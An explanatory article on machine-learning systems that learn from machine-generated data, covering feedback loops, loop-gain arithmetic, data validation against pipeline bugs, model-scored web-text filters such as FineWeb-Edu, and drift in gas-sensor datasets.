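# Machine-Learning Models That Learn from Other Machines: Feedback Loops, Data Quality and Model Collapse

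## How a model comes to learn from other machines

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a program's rules from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write them. The resulting program is called a model, and it contains numbers (parameters) that the algorithm adjusts to make the model's output fit the examples. Some examples come from people, who label pictures or type in records. Many others come from sensors, web services and other models, and no person looks at more than a small fraction of them.

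Collecting data by machine makes large datasets affordable, but it can also multiply mistakes. A clerk who miscopies a figure makes one mistake, whereas a faulty sensor can repeat the same error every few seconds. An algorithm will fit a model to faulty readings just as it would to correct ones, and if the model's output also affects the data for its successor, the error may recur. Researchers want to know when such errors die out, persist or grow, and who or what decides that an input is fit to learn from.

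### From a phone to a trained model

Arrival times in Google Maps are a convenient example because Google has published a fair amount about how it produces them. Phones running the app send in their locations. Google pools these to estimate current speeds and combines the estimate with a record of past traffic, as Lau (2020), a product manager at the company, explained in *Google Maps 101*. On one Californian freeway, that record might show cars travelling at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon.

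*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the model that then turned this material into arrival times. Its training data, the examples from which the algorithm learns, consisted of trips, with one example for each journey along a given stretch of about twenty short road segments. The inputs described the traffic before the trip, with live speeds for seventeen two-minute windows and typical speeds for that time of day and week, averaged over the past seventeen weeks. The label, the answer the model should learn to give, was the number of seconds the trip actually took. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the predicted seconds come close to the labels. Nobody timed the trips by hand, but the labels were good enough that in Sydney the new model produced over 40 per cent fewer badly wrong arrival times than the previous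 system.

Each phone here is an endpoint, an address or device from which a program receives data automatically. A city's traffic department can also supply an endpoint. Google's *Roads Management Insights concepts* lists such departments among the company's sources, along with users' reports of crashes and roadworks. An endpoint-fed pipeline is the chain of programs that takes data from endpoints to a model without a person reviewing individual records. Typically, one program receives messages that each contain a position and a time, and a second matches successive positions to a road and calculates a speed. At some point, a validation check, an automatic rule that accepts, flags or rejects incoming data, discards the messages that break the rule. The pipeline stores the rest, and periodic training runs use the stored data to produce a model. People write all of these programs before the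 data arrive.

Suppose most trips along one stretch of road take about four minutes, a fair number take six, and one in a thousand takes forty because of a crash. This pattern of values and their frequencies is a distribution, and the rare cases make up its tail. Because the tail supplies few examples, a model can predict well on average but badly on the day of the crash. Examples can also be scarce for an entire road. Google says its system relies more heavily on past patterns where few phones report data.

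Data distributions also change. Traffic worldwide fell by up to half when lockdowns began in early 2020, and Lau wrote that Google responded by making its models give more weight to patterns from the previous two to four weeks. The general remedy is retraining, or fitting the model again on newer data. Retraining is also when a model can begin to learn from its own past output. One round of training a model and using it to produce data for the next model is called a generation.

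### One-way feeds, loops through the world and direct loops

In a one-way feed, data flow from the endpoints to the model, and the model's outputs do not affect later data. A university group that predicts arrival times from recorded traffic but does not show drivers the predictions has a one-way feed, even if it retrains the model every night. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that a growing dataset does not create a feedback loop if the new data do not depend on the model's decisions.

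If a source is wrong by a fixed amount, the model learns the error and keeps it until someone fixes the source and retrains the model. A source can also drift, which means it changes gradually in a way that alters what its readings mean. For example, if a growing share of the phones on a street belong to cyclists, a low average speed stops being evidence of a traffic jam. When the source is itself a model, even fixing it can cause problems. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe an input signal that has long been miscalibrated. The model that uses the signal has probably adjusted to the miscalibration, so correcting the signal without notice can make that model's output worse.

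A feedback loop exists when a model's output affects the data on which it, or a successor, later trains. Google Maps could create one. When it predicts heavy traffic ahead, it looks for another route. If drivers take that route, speeds change on both roads, and their phones report the new speeds. This is a loop through the world, because the model changes the traffic being measured. Every record in it can still be real data, meaning data from the process the model should learn, because the cars did travel at those speeds.

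In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated how navigation services affect traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, because the effect is hard to observe from outside the companies. They took routes from several commercial services and raised the share of drivers following them from zero to 100 per cent. The number of road segments in use rose very slightly at low adoption, but at full adoption it fell by about 12 to 14 per cent in Florence, 10 to 14 per cent in Rome and 4 to 7 per cent in Milan. This is evidence that the services' output changes traffic, which is half of the feedback loop. The services were not retrained on the resulting traffic, so the experiment does not show how a retrained model would respond to the change.

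The output can also determine what data gets collected. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. Similarly, the app will get few readings from a street if it sends few drivers there.

In a direct loop, a model's output is used as training data. Suppose a navigation company filled gaps in its records for quiet roads with its model's predicted times, then trained the next version on the completed table. Those entries would be synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model, and they would reach the next version without first influencing any driver. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) describes an example from the web, in which people post photographs tagged by a model and a later model learns from the tags. The developer may use replacement, training each generation only on data from the previous one, or accumulation,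 which keeps all earlier data, real and synthetic, and adds the new. This choice strongly affects model collapse, the degradation of models over generations of training on synthetic data, though definitions of the term vary.

Authors use different terms for these loops. Sculley and colleagues call a loop "direct" when a model influences the selection of its future training data, which the division above would usually class as a loop through the world. They also explain how a one-way feed can become a loop without anyone deciding to create one. An engineer finds another team's predictions in a log and uses them as an input without telling that team. If the engineer's system then affects the data that the first model receives, the two models form a loop that neither team's diagram shows.

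### The arithmetic of a loop

Loop gain, written $g$, is the fraction of an error that returns after one trip round the loop. If $e_t$ is the error at round $t$, and each round adds a fresh bias $b$, then

$$e_{t+1} = g\,e_t + b.$$

When $b = 0$, a single error shrinks toward zero for any $g$ between zero and one. At $g = 0.5$, an error of eight minutes in the predicted travel time falls to four minutes after one round, then two, then one. At $g = 0.9$, the error takes seven rounds to fall by half.

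A constant bias persists from round to round. Suppose that the method of filling gaps makes travel times $b = 1$ minute too short in every round. The error is one minute after the first round, and one minute plus $g$ times the previous error after the second. As the rounds continue, the total error $b(1 + g + g^2 + \dots)$ approaches $b/(1-g)$. This is the only error that the loop leaves unchanged, as solving $e = ge + b$ confirms.

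| Loop gain $g$ | Single error of 1 minute, ten rounds later | Bias of 1 minute a round, after ten rounds | Where the bias settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 10 minutes |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 15.9 | no limit |

The bias eventually doubles at $g = 0.5$ and grows tenfold at $g = 0.9$. After only three rounds, though, the error is 2.7 minutes at $g = 0.9$ and 3.3 minutes at $g = 1.1$, so a team with noisy measurements could easily confuse a loop that will level off with one that will not.

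Taori and Hashimoto proved a result of the same form for a direct loop with accumulation. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the current model labels $k$. If training on the initial data shifts the model's bias away from that of its data by at most $\delta$, and more data do not make this worse, the total added bias never exceeds $\delta(m+k)/m$. This bound equals $\delta/(1-g)$, where $g = k/(m+k)$ is the machine's share of the new labels. It is twice the one-round error $\delta$ when the machine supplies half of the new labels, and ten times $\delta$ when it supplies 90% of them. The actual added bias may be smaller. The proof also assumes that the labels change but the distribution of photographs does not, which would often be untrue of a loop through the world.

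The size of $\delta$ depends on how a model picks its answers. In the paper's illustration, 67 per cent of the women in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always gives the likelier answer labels every new picture "nurse", and when there are as many new pictures as old, the share labelled "nurse" has risen to 83 per cent. A model that answers "nurse" at random 67 per cent of the time is right on only about 56 per cent of pictures, compared with 67 per cent for the first model, but it keeps the share at 67 per cent.

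For loops through the world, *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a counterpart to the condition $g < 1$. It studies models whose predictions change the data they later receive, and proves that repeated retraining settles down if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the parameters move. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises: $\gamma$ is how sharply it curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope changes. The ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ corresponds to loop gain. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee lapses if any of its assumptions fails. Neural networks generally fail the one about curvature. Even when retraining settles down, the resulting model can be some way from the best available one.

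Some loops never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Cases like this arise when decisions follow a threshold. A crude navigation app could also alternate, sending everyone off road A because of a jam, then sending everyone back when the next day's data show that A is clear. This corresponds to $g = -1$ in the formula.

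The phrase "no limit" also describes the formula better than it describes real systems. A percentage cannot exceed 100, and a road can hold only a limited number of cars. Pagan and colleagues note that self-reinforcing feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, such as the formula. They simulated a recommendation service with 1,000 users in two groups. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. The less interested group fell from 504 members to 89 and then stayed at that size, so the distortion was lasting but finite. In another simulation, the service initially underestimated one group's interest, and the loop removed the bias because each round added accurate new information about what users liked.

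The errors described so far are systematic, meaning they lean the same way in every round, but random sampling error can also make a model lose rare cases. Even with an unbiased method, a sample of 1,000 trips will miss a one-in-a-thousand event, such as a forty-minute trip, about 37 per cent of the time. The next sample from the real road may well include one. But if each model's output replaces the real data used to train the next, a model that saw no forty-minute trips may produce none, and its successor cannot recover them from that output. The longest trips may therefore disappear from the data while the average travel time barely changes.

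### Four questions about an input

A pipeline has to accept or reject each input, and "valid" can mean that the input is well formed, that it is plausible, that it is true, or that it came from the process the model should learn.

In Berlin, the artist Simon Weckert loaded a handcart with 99 phones, each with its own SIM card and running Google Maps navigation, and had someone wheel it through the streets. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the map then showed a traffic jam on an empty road. Google Maps also routes real cars away from streets it marks red, as Ahlert (2020) notes in *Google Maps Hacks*, a text on the artist's site. Android Authority at first allowed that the stunt might be a ruse, but Google's good-humoured reply did not dispute Weckert's account.

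The phones' messages were presumably well formed, since the ordinary app produced them. Walking pace is plausible on a city street at rush hour. The readings were also true, because the phones were moving that slowly. They failed only on the fourth question, because Google wanted to measure motor traffic and there was none. The jam did not appear when the cart stood still. It also did not appear when a vehicle drove past at normal speed, so a reading from one real vehicle could outweigh those from the 99 phones in the cart.

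A rule can settle the first question from the message alone, by checking that the fields are present and that the speed is a number. The second needs a range or a comparison with earlier values, which is still easy to program. Such a rule could reject a car speed of 900 kilometres an hour in town, for example. But a tight range deletes rare but correct values, such as the forty-minute trip, along with the errors. Checking whether a message is true requires evidence from outside it, such as a second instrument that measured the same thing. Checking its origin requires provenance, a record of where the data came from and how it has been changed since. A travel time in a table is usually a bare number, which Sculley and colleagues count as a warning sign. They argue that a prediction should carry information about the model that produced it.

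Synthetic data pass the first two tests almost by design, since a model fitted to travel times produces numbers that look like travel times. Developers can add a verifier (a test, program, model or person) to judge whether a synthetic example is correct before it goes into training. This addresses the third test but not the fourth, because a predicted time of four minutes may be correct to the second even though no car has driven the road.

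## A failed server call that becomes training data

Companies often train a model on records of its own recent use. A program logs the model's inputs, later adds the outcome, such as whether the customer bought anything, and passes the completed record to the next training run. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how one small bug could spread through such a pipeline.

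In their example, new data arrive and a newly trained model goes into use every day. An engineer reorganises some code and accidentally breaks a call to a backend service, a program on another server that supplies one of the model's inputs. For one slice of the traffic, such as the customers in one country, the call now fails and returns an error value, -1. The input should be a whole number, which -1 is, so no program stops. The model keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate for that slice. The logged records containing -1 then become training data for the next model, and this repeats every day until someone finds the bug.

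The effect on the next model depends on which input is broken. Suppose an online shop uses a model to predict which customers will buy something this week, and the broken input is the number of days since each customer's last order. People who ordered recently tend to order again, so the model gives higher predictions for lower numbers. Since -1 is lower than the figure for someone who ordered today, the model may overestimate purchases throughout the affected country. After retraining on enough records that pair -1 with ordinary rates of buying, the model predicts roughly the country's average for everyone there. This removes the overestimate, but the model can no longer use this input to distinguish customers who ordered yesterday from those who last ordered a year ago.

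This is still a one-way feed because the model's predictions do not make the call fail. The error continues for a while after the fault ends.

### How quickly bad records fill the training data

How quickly bad records replace good ones depends on how far back the training data go. For example (these figures are not from the paper), if each model trains on the latest 30 days, each day has the same number of records, and every call for the affected slice fails, then after $t$ days bad records make up $t/30$ of the slice's training data, up to a maximum of one. That is half after 15 days and all of it after 30.

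Fixing the bug does not remove the bad records. If engineers repair the call after ten days, a third of the slice's records are bad, and that share holds until day 30, when the oldest bad day begins to drop out of the window. The last bad record leaves on day 40. Engineers can delete the bad days sooner, but only if someone has kept track of the dates. Sculley and colleagues give a feature logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September as an example of the details that accumulate in a system's configuration. The repair can also disturb a model that has adjusted to the fault, as with the miscalibrated signal described earlier.

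### What a validation system checks

A validation system checks the data before training. It relies on a schema, a document that lists each feature (an input to the model) and its expected properties, which usually include its type, whether it must be present and which values it may take. Software can draft the schema from a sample of data, and engineers then correct it.

The number of days since an order cannot be negative, so a minimum of zero would reject -1 on the first day, but somebody has to think to set it. The same minimum would not work for a temperature in Celsius, where -1 is an ordinary value. If the sample used for the draft already contains the error, the software could list -1 as a permitted value.

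A value can also be legal but far too common. To catch this, the system compares the distribution of a feature in today's data with yesterday's. Zinkevich and colleagues measure the difference as the largest change in the share of any single value,

$$d(p,q) = \max_v |p(v) - q(v)|,$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of today's records with value $v$ and $q(v)$ is yesterday's share. An engineer can then set the threshold in plain terms, for example by requesting an alert when any value's share moves by more than one percentage point. Standard significance tests work less well here, because with millions of records they flag differences too small to matter.

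If the affected country has 4 per cent of the shop's customers, the share of -1 values in the whole dataset jumps from zero to 4 per cent on the first day. This triggers an alert if the threshold is one percentage point, but not if it is five. The tighter threshold will also trigger alerts at weekends and on public holidays, and a team that gets one every Saturday will probably stop reading them. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues argue in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* that validation needs careful calibration because even subtle changes in the input can have unpredictable effects on a model.

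The system can also compare the training data with serving data, the inputs that the model receives in live use. For the affected country alone, the two comparisons would develop as follows:

| Days since the call began to fail | Bad share of the country's training data | Gap between serving and training data | Change in serving data since the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97 points | 100 points |
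| 2 | 7% | 93 points | 0 |
| 15 | 50% | 50 points | 0 |
| 30 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The day-to-day comparison can reveal the fault only once. The gap between serving and training data lasts longer, but it closes as bad records fill the training data, and by day 30 the two datasets match exactly. Sculley and colleagues also recommend comparing how often the model predicts an outcome with how often it happens. This check would probably detect the overestimated purchases in the first days, but they warn that a model that only ever predicts the average also passes, and the retrained model would be close to that in the affected country. All three signals are strongest at the start, so a team that misses them then may later see nothing wrong.

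Google built its checks into the software that its product teams use for training, and Zinkevich and colleagues report several faults that the checks caught. The team behind recommendations in the Google Play app store found features that were present in the training data but always missing from the serving logs. Removing the mismatch raised the app install rate on the store's main page by 2 per cent. In another product, separate code produced the training and live versions of a text feature, so the text contained capitals in the training data but was all lower case in live use. The team converted the training text to lower case, and the model measurably improved. These reports come from the company that built the checks, and they cannot include errors that the checks missed. Both faults were also easy to detect, because a program could compare the two versions of the data and find where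 they disagreed.

The schema and the day-to-day comparison address two of the four questions about an input, those of form and plausibility. A sensor that drifts slowly can still pass every daily comparison. Comparing training data with serving data can reveal training records that differ from live traffic, which gives partial evidence on whether the data came from the process the model should learn. None of these checks can establish that a value is true. If the failed call had returned each customer's figure from the previous week instead of -1, every number would have satisfied the schema and the distribution would hardly have changed. Someone would have to compare the figures with the shop's own order records to find that error.

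### Systems that affect one another

A schema describes one pipeline's data, but other systems may also depend on the model. Sculley and colleagues call such a system an undeclared consumer when, as in the earlier example, its engineer uses another team's predictions without telling that team. In the shop, a team that sends discount vouchers might use the purchase predictions this way, to skip customers who seem likely to buy anyway. When the bug inflates predictions for one country, customers there get fewer vouchers and perhaps buy less, and the next purchase model learns from those lower sales, which creates a feedback loop. The sales figures are correct, so they pass every check, and the purchase team has no reason to suspect the vouchers.

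Sculley and colleagues use the term "hidden feedback loop" for two systems that influence each other indirectly through the world. One of their examples is a web page on which one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. Improving either system changes what visitors click, and both systems use the clicks as data. The systems can also belong to different companies. If two investment firms each use a model to predict share prices, a bug in one firm's model can change that firm's trades, and those trades can change the prices that the other firm's model receives.

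The remedies are mostly organisational. A company can restrict access to a model's output, so that other teams have to ask for it, or require each team to label the data sources its system uses, so that a program can trace the connections. A team can also work from a frozen copy of another model's output until it has examined the new version, though the copy may go out of date. For the failed call, the most useful measure on Sculley and colleagues' list may be to pass on alerts from the systems that supply data. The backend team may well know within minutes that calls are failing, and the shop could stop logging training data until the fault is fixed. But a company can arrange alerts only with suppliers it knows about, and restricting access to its own logs would not help the two investment firms.

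### Filters built from a model's ratings

The problem is harder for the data used to train a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, because nobody can write a schema for a good web page. Some developers therefore have a model score the pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the best documented example, FineWeb-Edu, which was built at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

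They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reduced 96 of its snapshots to a dataset called FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). This stage used fixed rules much like those in a schema. One rule removes pages on which 12 per cent or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, because many such pages consist of menus and lists. The team then had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, score 460,000 of the pages for educational value on a scale from zero to five. They instructed it to add a point for each criterion a page met, and to concentrate on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour technical abstracts.

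Running such a large model over all of FineWeb would have taken too much computation, so the team used 410,000 of the ratings to train a classifier, a much smaller model that predicts the score Llama would give, and set aside 50,000 to test it. The classifier scored every page, and the team kept those whose score rounded to 3 or higher. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the team's online account of the project, this removed 92 per cent of the data and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

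In the test, the classifier scored 82 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages. The team treated Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so the score measures how well the classifier imitates Llama, not whether either model recognises a good page. For stronger evidence, Penedo and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models on 350 billion tokens each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 37 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 33 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 per cent. Some of this gain may arise because the filter keeps pages that resemble the tests. For *Gaperon* (2025), a set of French and English language models, researchers hid test questions in a large collection of web pages and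 found that the filters associated with more efficient training also ranked the questions higher.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects, leaving FineWeb-Edu with relatively more pages about education and history and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. A different classifier would have selected different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a paper on another dataset built from Common Crawl, compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one that favours informative pages. In one snapshot, only 368 websites were in the top thousand for both classifiers.

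Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how the filter treats machine-rewritten text. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas. About 6 or 7 per cent of the pages (the paper gives both figures) went from rejected to accepted. One was a customer's review of a chocolate-flavoured tea. The rewrite added no new information about tea, but the score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, enough for admission to an educational dataset.

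The experiment does not separate the effect of machine authorship from that of style, because nobody rewrote the same pages by hand in an encyclopaedic style. A filter that rewards tidy headings and an impersonal tone might favour human encyclopaedists just as much, but machines can produce that style in bulk. According to *Gaperon*, one widely used filter, the classifier behind the DCLM dataset, was trained with machine-written instructions among its examples of good writing. Well-formatted text can also be wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that public filtering pipelines select documents by their format, so generated code, most of it faulty, passed almost as often as real code.

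Model-scored filters can also create a feedback loop even when the training data contains no synthetic text. Hugging Face quotes Meta's statement that it used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that selected training text for Llama 3. Llama 3 then scored the pages for FineWeb-Edu, a dataset anyone can use to train another model. Each model can thus influence which text the next one is trained on. Nobody in these studies measured the loop gain. That would require training several generations, each with a filter based on the previous model, and checking whether the preference for a certain style weakened or grew.

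Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The paper on *SynthSentry* (2026), a tool for detecting synthetic text, argues that inspection cannot catch machine-written material and that developers should assume any large crawl contains an unknown amount of it. In 2024, Hugging Face found that phrases typical of ChatGPT had become much more common in recent crawls, but that small models trained on those crawls showed no drastic harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering may become unimportant with enough computation, because models trained on raw Common Crawl would eventually outperform those trained on filtered text. It projects that this could take as many as $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, far more than any training run so far has used. The experiments also used pages collected before 2023, which probably included little machine-written text, so they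 provide little evidence about crawls that contain a lot of it.

### Does automation remove human judgement?

No person approved the -1 records or the tea review, but people had exercised judgement earlier. Someone decided which values the schema would allow and how large a change should trigger an alert. At Hugging Face, people wrote the scoring instructions, compared several thresholds and chose 3, because a higher one improved results on knowledge tests but worsened them on tests of everyday reasoning. People also have to choose what counts as good data. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which describes a dataset made by filtering web text line by line, notes that there is no universal standard for high-quality data and defines it for its purposes as continuous, human-written English from a page's main content. It then uses a language model to pick out the lines that qualify.

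This reply works well for a rule such as "at least zero", which leaves nothing to interpret. It works less well for instructions such as those given to Llama for FineWeb-Edu, which ask whether a page is coherent and suitable for schools. People chose the criteria, but the model judged whether each page met them, so some of the judgement in the dataset was not made by anyone in advance. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave the same criteria to master's students, three for each of 100 pages, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those from a later version of Llama. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Still, with a threshold of 3, a difference that large could change whether many pages are included.

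Another weakness of judging in advance is that the data change afterwards. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers often set thresholds by hand, and that these may no longer be valid once a model has trained on new data. Hugging Face compared its thresholds on pages from a single crawl in early 2024. A threshold of 3 may select different kinds of pages once more of the web has passed through a language model.

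Defenders of automation can rightly argue that people could not have rated all of FineWeb. At 250 words a minute, and counting a token as three-quarters of a word, one person would need about 375,000 working years to read it. Using Llama also saved money and time on the sample of 460,000 pages that set the standard, but people could have rated those pages. At a minute each, the work would have taken one person just under four working years, or a team of 40 about five weeks.

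Human raters would also have made errors, and tired ones might have been less consistent than the model. For the failed call, how well a human reader compares with an automated check depends on the share of records affected. Someone who read 100 random records from the shop each day would see about four with -1, and might well ask how a customer's last order could be in the future, even if nobody had written a rule against it. If the fault affected only one customer in a thousand, the same reader would miss it on nine days out of ten, while a rule setting a minimum of zero would catch it on the first day.

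An alert usually goes to an engineer, who judges the case and can repair the source or, if the new value is legitimate, change the schema to allow it. A hurried engineer may change the schema just to stop the alert, and the next -1 will then pass without one. Sculley and colleagues consider it brittle to rely on human responses when time is short, and they recommend systems that can act on their own. In the shop, such a system could withhold the suspect records from training until the engineer decides.

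## Sensor readings: gas-sensor drift and the Antarctic ozone record

A validation check can accept a wrong reading or reject a correct one. Physical instruments seldom fail as obviously as the server call that returned -1. A chemical sensor that slowly loses sensitivity keeps producing ordinary numbers, while a working instrument may record something so unusual that it looks like a fault.

### Sixteen gas sensors over three years

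A metal-oxide gas sensor contains a heated layer whose electrical resistance changes when gas reaches it. Each sensor responds to many gases, so engineers combine several types into an "electronic nose" and train a classifier to recognise each gas by its pattern of responses. These patterns drift, so the same gas can give different readings a year later. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the surface of the layer rearranges itself with age and that molecules of earlier gases stick to it.

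To study drift, Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, exposed the same 16 sensors to six gases over 36 months. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes the procedure. For each measurement, a computer sent dry air through a small sealed chamber for 50 seconds, then air containing one of the gases for 100 seconds, then clean air for 200 seconds. Because the computer controlled which gas entered, the labels did not depend on the sensors. Software condensed the responses into 128 numbers, eight for each sensor. The team made 13,910 measurements and grouped them by month into ten batches. They paused for five months before the last batch to let the sensors become contaminated.

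The gases remained easy to tell apart within any one period. Classifiers trained on nine-tenths of a batch and tested on the rest named the right gas 99 to 100 per cent of the time, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012). Accuracy fell when the training and test data came from different months. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2015) gives the figures below for a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, and for the correction Vergara and colleagues proposed. The last column comes from Fonollosa and colleagues' counts.

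| Test batch | Months | Trained on batch 1 | Trained on the previous batch | Vergara's ensemble | Toluene in the test batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–10 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 61% | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 51% | 90% | 93% | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 18% | 56% | 94% | 0 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 28% | 43% | 69% | 20% |
| 7 | 21 | 29% | 84% | 70% | 16% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 20% | 92% | 91% | 6% |
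| 9 | 24, 30 | 34% | 63% | 77% | 21% |
| 10 | 36 | 34% | 23% | 65% | 17% |

By month 16, the classifier trained on the first two months was hardly more accurate than random guessing among the six gases, which would be right about 17 per cent of the time. Its output still looked normal because it was always one of the six gas names. Training on the most recent batch instead raised average accuracy from 39 to 68 per cent, but accuracy was only 23 per cent after the five-month pause.

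The ensemble keeps classifiers trained in different periods and combines their weighted answers. It averaged 80 per cent, and its 65 per cent on the last batch was the best of any method Zhang and Zhang compared. However, it needs labelled measurements from every period, and in ordinary use someone has to produce them by releasing known gases into the device.

Besides drift, the mix of gases also changes between batches. *Anchor PCA* (2026), a paper that uses the same data, notes that this mix varies strongly over time. Batch 5, for example, contains no toluene, so a classifier trained on it cannot learn to recognise that gas, which makes up a fifth of batch 6. Even with perfect sensors, it would score at most 80 per cent there. The fall in the table therefore overstates the effect of drift in some rows, but not all, since batches 1 and 9 both include every gas and classifiers trained on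 either still did badly on batch 10.

### Later attempts at correction

Zhang and Zhang proposed adjusting an old classifier with a few labelled measurements from the new period. Starting from batch 1, a version with 20 new measurements per batch averaged 81 per cent accuracy, and another version with 50 averaged 92 per cent. At the pace of the original experiment, 50 measurements would take almost five hours. Both versions stayed below 60 per cent on the last batch, perhaps because the sensors had changed too much for the oldest data to help.

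Splitting sensor data at random into training and test sets hides drift, because the training data then include measurements from the same months as the test data. A device in use could never have such training data. In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) first pooled all ten batches and split them this way. Both the support vector machine and Vergara's ensemble had F1 scores of 0.98. When the researchers trained on the first five batches and tested on the last five, the scores fell to 0.43 for the support vector machine and 0.29 for the ensemble.

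Schaller and colleagues' own method, in which software chooses and combines several kinds of classifier, scored 0.76 on the harder test, well ahead of the next best at 0.60 but still with many errors. The test also disadvantaged the ensemble, which Vergara and colleagues designed to receive new labelled batches over time. Toluene makes up 2 per cent of the first five batches but 17 per cent of the last five, so the drop again reflects both drift and a change in the mix of gases.

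Progress since then is hard to judge. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports strong results on the 2012 data for a network modelled on the sense of smell, but for each method it gives only the result for the gas that the method recognised best. Readers therefore cannot tell how well any of the methods would work in a device that has to detect all six gases.

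### When the date gives away the gas

Dennler and colleagues found a more serious flaw in another dataset, which is easily confused with the first because Vergara led both projects. His team recorded ten gases over 16 months with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel and published the data in 2013. The dataset became a standard benchmark for gas-recognition methods.

Each recording lasted 260 seconds, and the gas entered the tunnel after 20. Dennler and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first tenth of a second, before any gas had entered, and it still named the gas correctly in 94 per cent of the test recordings. The time stamps showed that the gases had been recorded in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The sensors had drifted in between, so their readings in clean air differed by recording date, which was enough to identify the gas.

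Researchers commonly correct for drift by subtracting each sensor's starting value. This removed the clue at time zero, but five seconds into the recording the classifier again did clearly better than chance, because drift within recordings also differed between periods. Dennler and colleagues then selected three gases recorded close together in time and the sensors that drifted least. With the starting value subtracted, accuracy rose only after the gas entered and reached little more than 60 per cent, against 33 per cent for guessing. The selected sensors stood slightly to one side of the gas plume, which may have made the task harder. Still, they concluded that earlier studies had very likely overestimated accuracy, and listed 17 publications that might need another look.

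This criticism applies only in part to the 2012 dataset. Fonollosa and colleagues state that the computer injected the gases in random order, which would prevent the gas from following the date so closely within a batch. But the description of the wind-tunnel experiment also mentioned a random order, and only the time stamps in the raw files made it possible to discover that the order was not random. The public files for the 2012 data contain processed numbers grouped by month, so an outsider cannot easily repeat the check.

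Researchers still use the wind-tunnel data. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) tests a method on recordings made at six distances from the gas source and treats the weaker signal at four metres as severe drift. A weak signal is a real difficulty, but it is different from a change in a sensor's response to the same gas. In *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) published a new dataset covering 12 months, 62 sensors and three substances. They made it because few drift datasets exist, and some of those are outdated or lack experimental detail.

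### A check that learns the fault

A simple alarm for a single sensor compares each day's reading with the mean of the previous 30 days and sounds when the two differ by more than three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures the sensor's usual day-to-day scatter. The alarm uses a moving average because outdoor air changes with the seasons, and an alarm tied to January's readings might sound all summer.

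Suppose the sensor drifts upwards by $d = 0.05$ standard deviations a day. After $t$ days, the drift has raised the reading by $dt$. The readings from the previous $w = 30$ days are on average $(w+1)/2 = 15.5$ days old, so drift has raised their mean by $d(t - 15.5)$. The gap between the two is

$$dt - d\left(t - \frac{w+1}{2}\right) = \frac{d(w+1)}{2} = 0.05 \times 15.5 \approx 0.8.$$

The gap does not depend on the number of days $t$, so it stays near 0.8 standard deviations. Drift alone never sets off the alarm, even though the sensor is off by about 18 standard deviations after a year. This error grows without any feedback loop, because each day's drift adds to it and nothing corrects it.

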